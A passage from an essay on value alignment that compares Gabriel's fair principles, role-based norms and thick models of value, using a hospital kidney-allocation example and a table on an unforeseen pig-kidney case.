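Collecting people's values does not settle which values a system may act on. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) reports that the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes between aligning a system with people's instructions, preferences, interests and values. Gabriel thinks data about people cannot determine which of these to use, or which values are right, because everyone could be mistaken. Someone also has to decide whether a machine should learn from people who are obviously unethical.

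He concludes that the main task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true morality and build it into machines. Even a developer with the correct moral theory would be imposing it on people who reasonably reject it.

This requires something different from stakeholders than an endorsed ranking. The second stakeholder in the kidney example endorses BLW, but he might still accept as a fair principle that a hospital serving everyone should not penalise patients on grounds that many of them dispute. A designer could look for such principles in what different moral traditions already share, such as basic rights. She could also ask what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be patients, donors or taxpayers.

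People can disagree about fairness too. The second stakeholder may think it unfair to let someone who drank heavily take a kidney from someone who didn't. Gabriel's approach then requires either a further argument that this stakeholder's view is unreasonable or a vote. Its advantage is that each side has to give reasons the other could accept, which rules out appeals to resentment or to one side's religion.

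Gabriel also doubts that developers can perfect the technology first and add whatever values they like later. Training a system to maximise a score fits moral theories that aim to maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It fits less well with rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. In the heart transplant project, for example, the formula is a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in life years can make up for any loss to patients from deprived areas. A participant who thinks each group has a right to a minimum share cannot express that through her weights.

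### Norms for different roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues against aligning every system with one set of values. A person's preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so there is no single set for a machine to match. People also use AI for too many purposes for one combined target to suit them all. The paper instead proposes that each system follow norms that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on. For example, a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, and a program that allocates kidneys as a good allocator would.

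People's different roles help to explain why their stated and endorsed preferences can differ. Suppose a surgeon's daughter needs a kidney. As a mother, the surgeon wants her daughter to get it, but the norm that a hospital should ignore such wishes applies to anyone who allocates organs. A developer can ask the surgeon what a good allocator should do without deciding which of her preferences is the real one.

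It also suggests a way to improve ratings. If a developer asks which of two answers is more honest, a rater may pick the one she likes better. The paper criticizes current methods for mixing up these two judgements. Asking about one norm at a time, and checking that raters understand it, would make the data more useful even if the developer changed nothing else about the training process.

Li gives an example from medicine. Nurses may learn to focus on care for the whole person and on speaking up for patients, while doctors concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. Averaging their preferences could produce a system that does neither job well. But she warns that it takes work for communities to discuss and communicate their values. Groups with more time and better organisations will find this easier, so a process meant to include everyone could increase existing inequalities.

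Agreement is the hardest requirement to meet. The five kidney stakeholders have no compromise available, even on their endorsed rankings, and they may not agree on what a good allocator does either. Relying on existing norms would be easier but could be much worse. In Huckleberry Finn's town, the norms for a good neighbour required Huck to turn Jim in. Requiring everyone affected to agree would have let Jim refuse, but it would also let the second stakeholder block any policy that ignores blame.

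In a new situation, a system can reason from the purpose of its role. An organ allocation program exists to distribute organs fairly and effectively, so it should not start using patients' social media posts just because no norm mentions them. Reasoning from purpose gives less definite guidance than a formula, but it can exclude options that a formula would allow.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and the three researchers behind the moral graph, bring several of these ideas together. They use "thick" for models that represent what a value is, why someone holds it and how it relates to other values, without deciding which values people should have. Such a model should meet three requirements:

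- It should distinguish values from other influences on choice, such as addiction, social pressure and passing fashions.
- It should represent norms and goals that people share.
- It should extend people's values to new situations in a way that others can trace and check.

The first requirement responds to a problem with preferences. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to family pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this by counting only informed preferences or using preferences about preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that these corrections rely on moral ideas from outside the theory, such as a view of what counts as full information.

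Their objection also applies to hyper-preferences. A hyper-preference can show that the first stakeholder puts LWB above BLW, but not why. She may value equal treatment, or she may be repeating what she thinks a decent person would say. The reason also affects what she would want in other cases. She would probably oppose penalising people who missed appointments if she values equal treatment, but she might support it if she only thinks that drinking is an illness.

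A general-purpose model constantly encounters cases outside any survey, and stakeholders' rankings alone give it nothing to reason from. A hospital making a one-time choice between three rules can reasonably skip asking stakeholders for their reasons, because asking takes longer and people often give reasons that do not explain their choices.

The harder question is who decides what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence but does not tell people what to say. The comparison works well for addiction, since few addicts would call their craving a value, but less well for blame. The second stakeholder may hold that people deserve to bear the consequences of their choices, which many philosophers would recognise as a moral view. A designer who suspects that this view comes from resentment could classify it as a distortion.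 The system would then exclude it from the count, and the stakeholder might never find out. A hospital could guard against this by showing stakeholders how the system has classified their answers and letting them dispute the classification.

### A kidney that nobody asked about

An unfamiliar case shows how these approaches differ. Suppose the hospital gets its first pig kidney, which doctors expect to last fewer years than a human one. None of the hospital's surveys mentioned pig kidneys.

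| Approach | What people have to provide | Who provides it | What happens with the pig kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected judgements | Relevant facts, and choices between patients | The public and hospital staff | The model predicts a choice but ignores where the kidney came from |
| Elicited results | Trade-offs between the results of whole policies | Stakeholders in the transplant system | The formula scores any policy whose results a simulator can predict |
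| Human ratings | Choices between answers | Usually paid raters | The model extends patterns from earlier ratings |
| Moral graph | Values, and judgements of which are wiser | Members of the public | The system uses the top value from the most similar context |
| Fair principles | Principles that people can accept despite disagreeing | Everyone affected | Someone has to interpret the principles |
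| Norms for roles | Standards for a good allocator | Everyone with a stake | The system reasons from the purpose of allocation |
| Thick models | Values and the reasons for them | Individuals and communities | The system applies the reasons to the new case |

The first four approaches will produce an answer quickly, but the hospital would have little reason to think its stakeholders endorse that answer. For example, the formula might recommend giving the pig kidney to an elderly patient because he would lose the fewest years when it failed. Some stakeholders would find this sensible, but others would object that older patients should not get the worse organs, and they had no chance to say so in the survey. The last three approaches are more likely to bring out that objection, but they may not resolve it before the kidney becomes unusable.

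A hospital could also ask its stakeholders in advance what the program should do in cases they have not considered. Some might want it to extend their earlier answers, while others might want a doctor to decide. When such a case arose, the hospital would at least know what they had agreed to.
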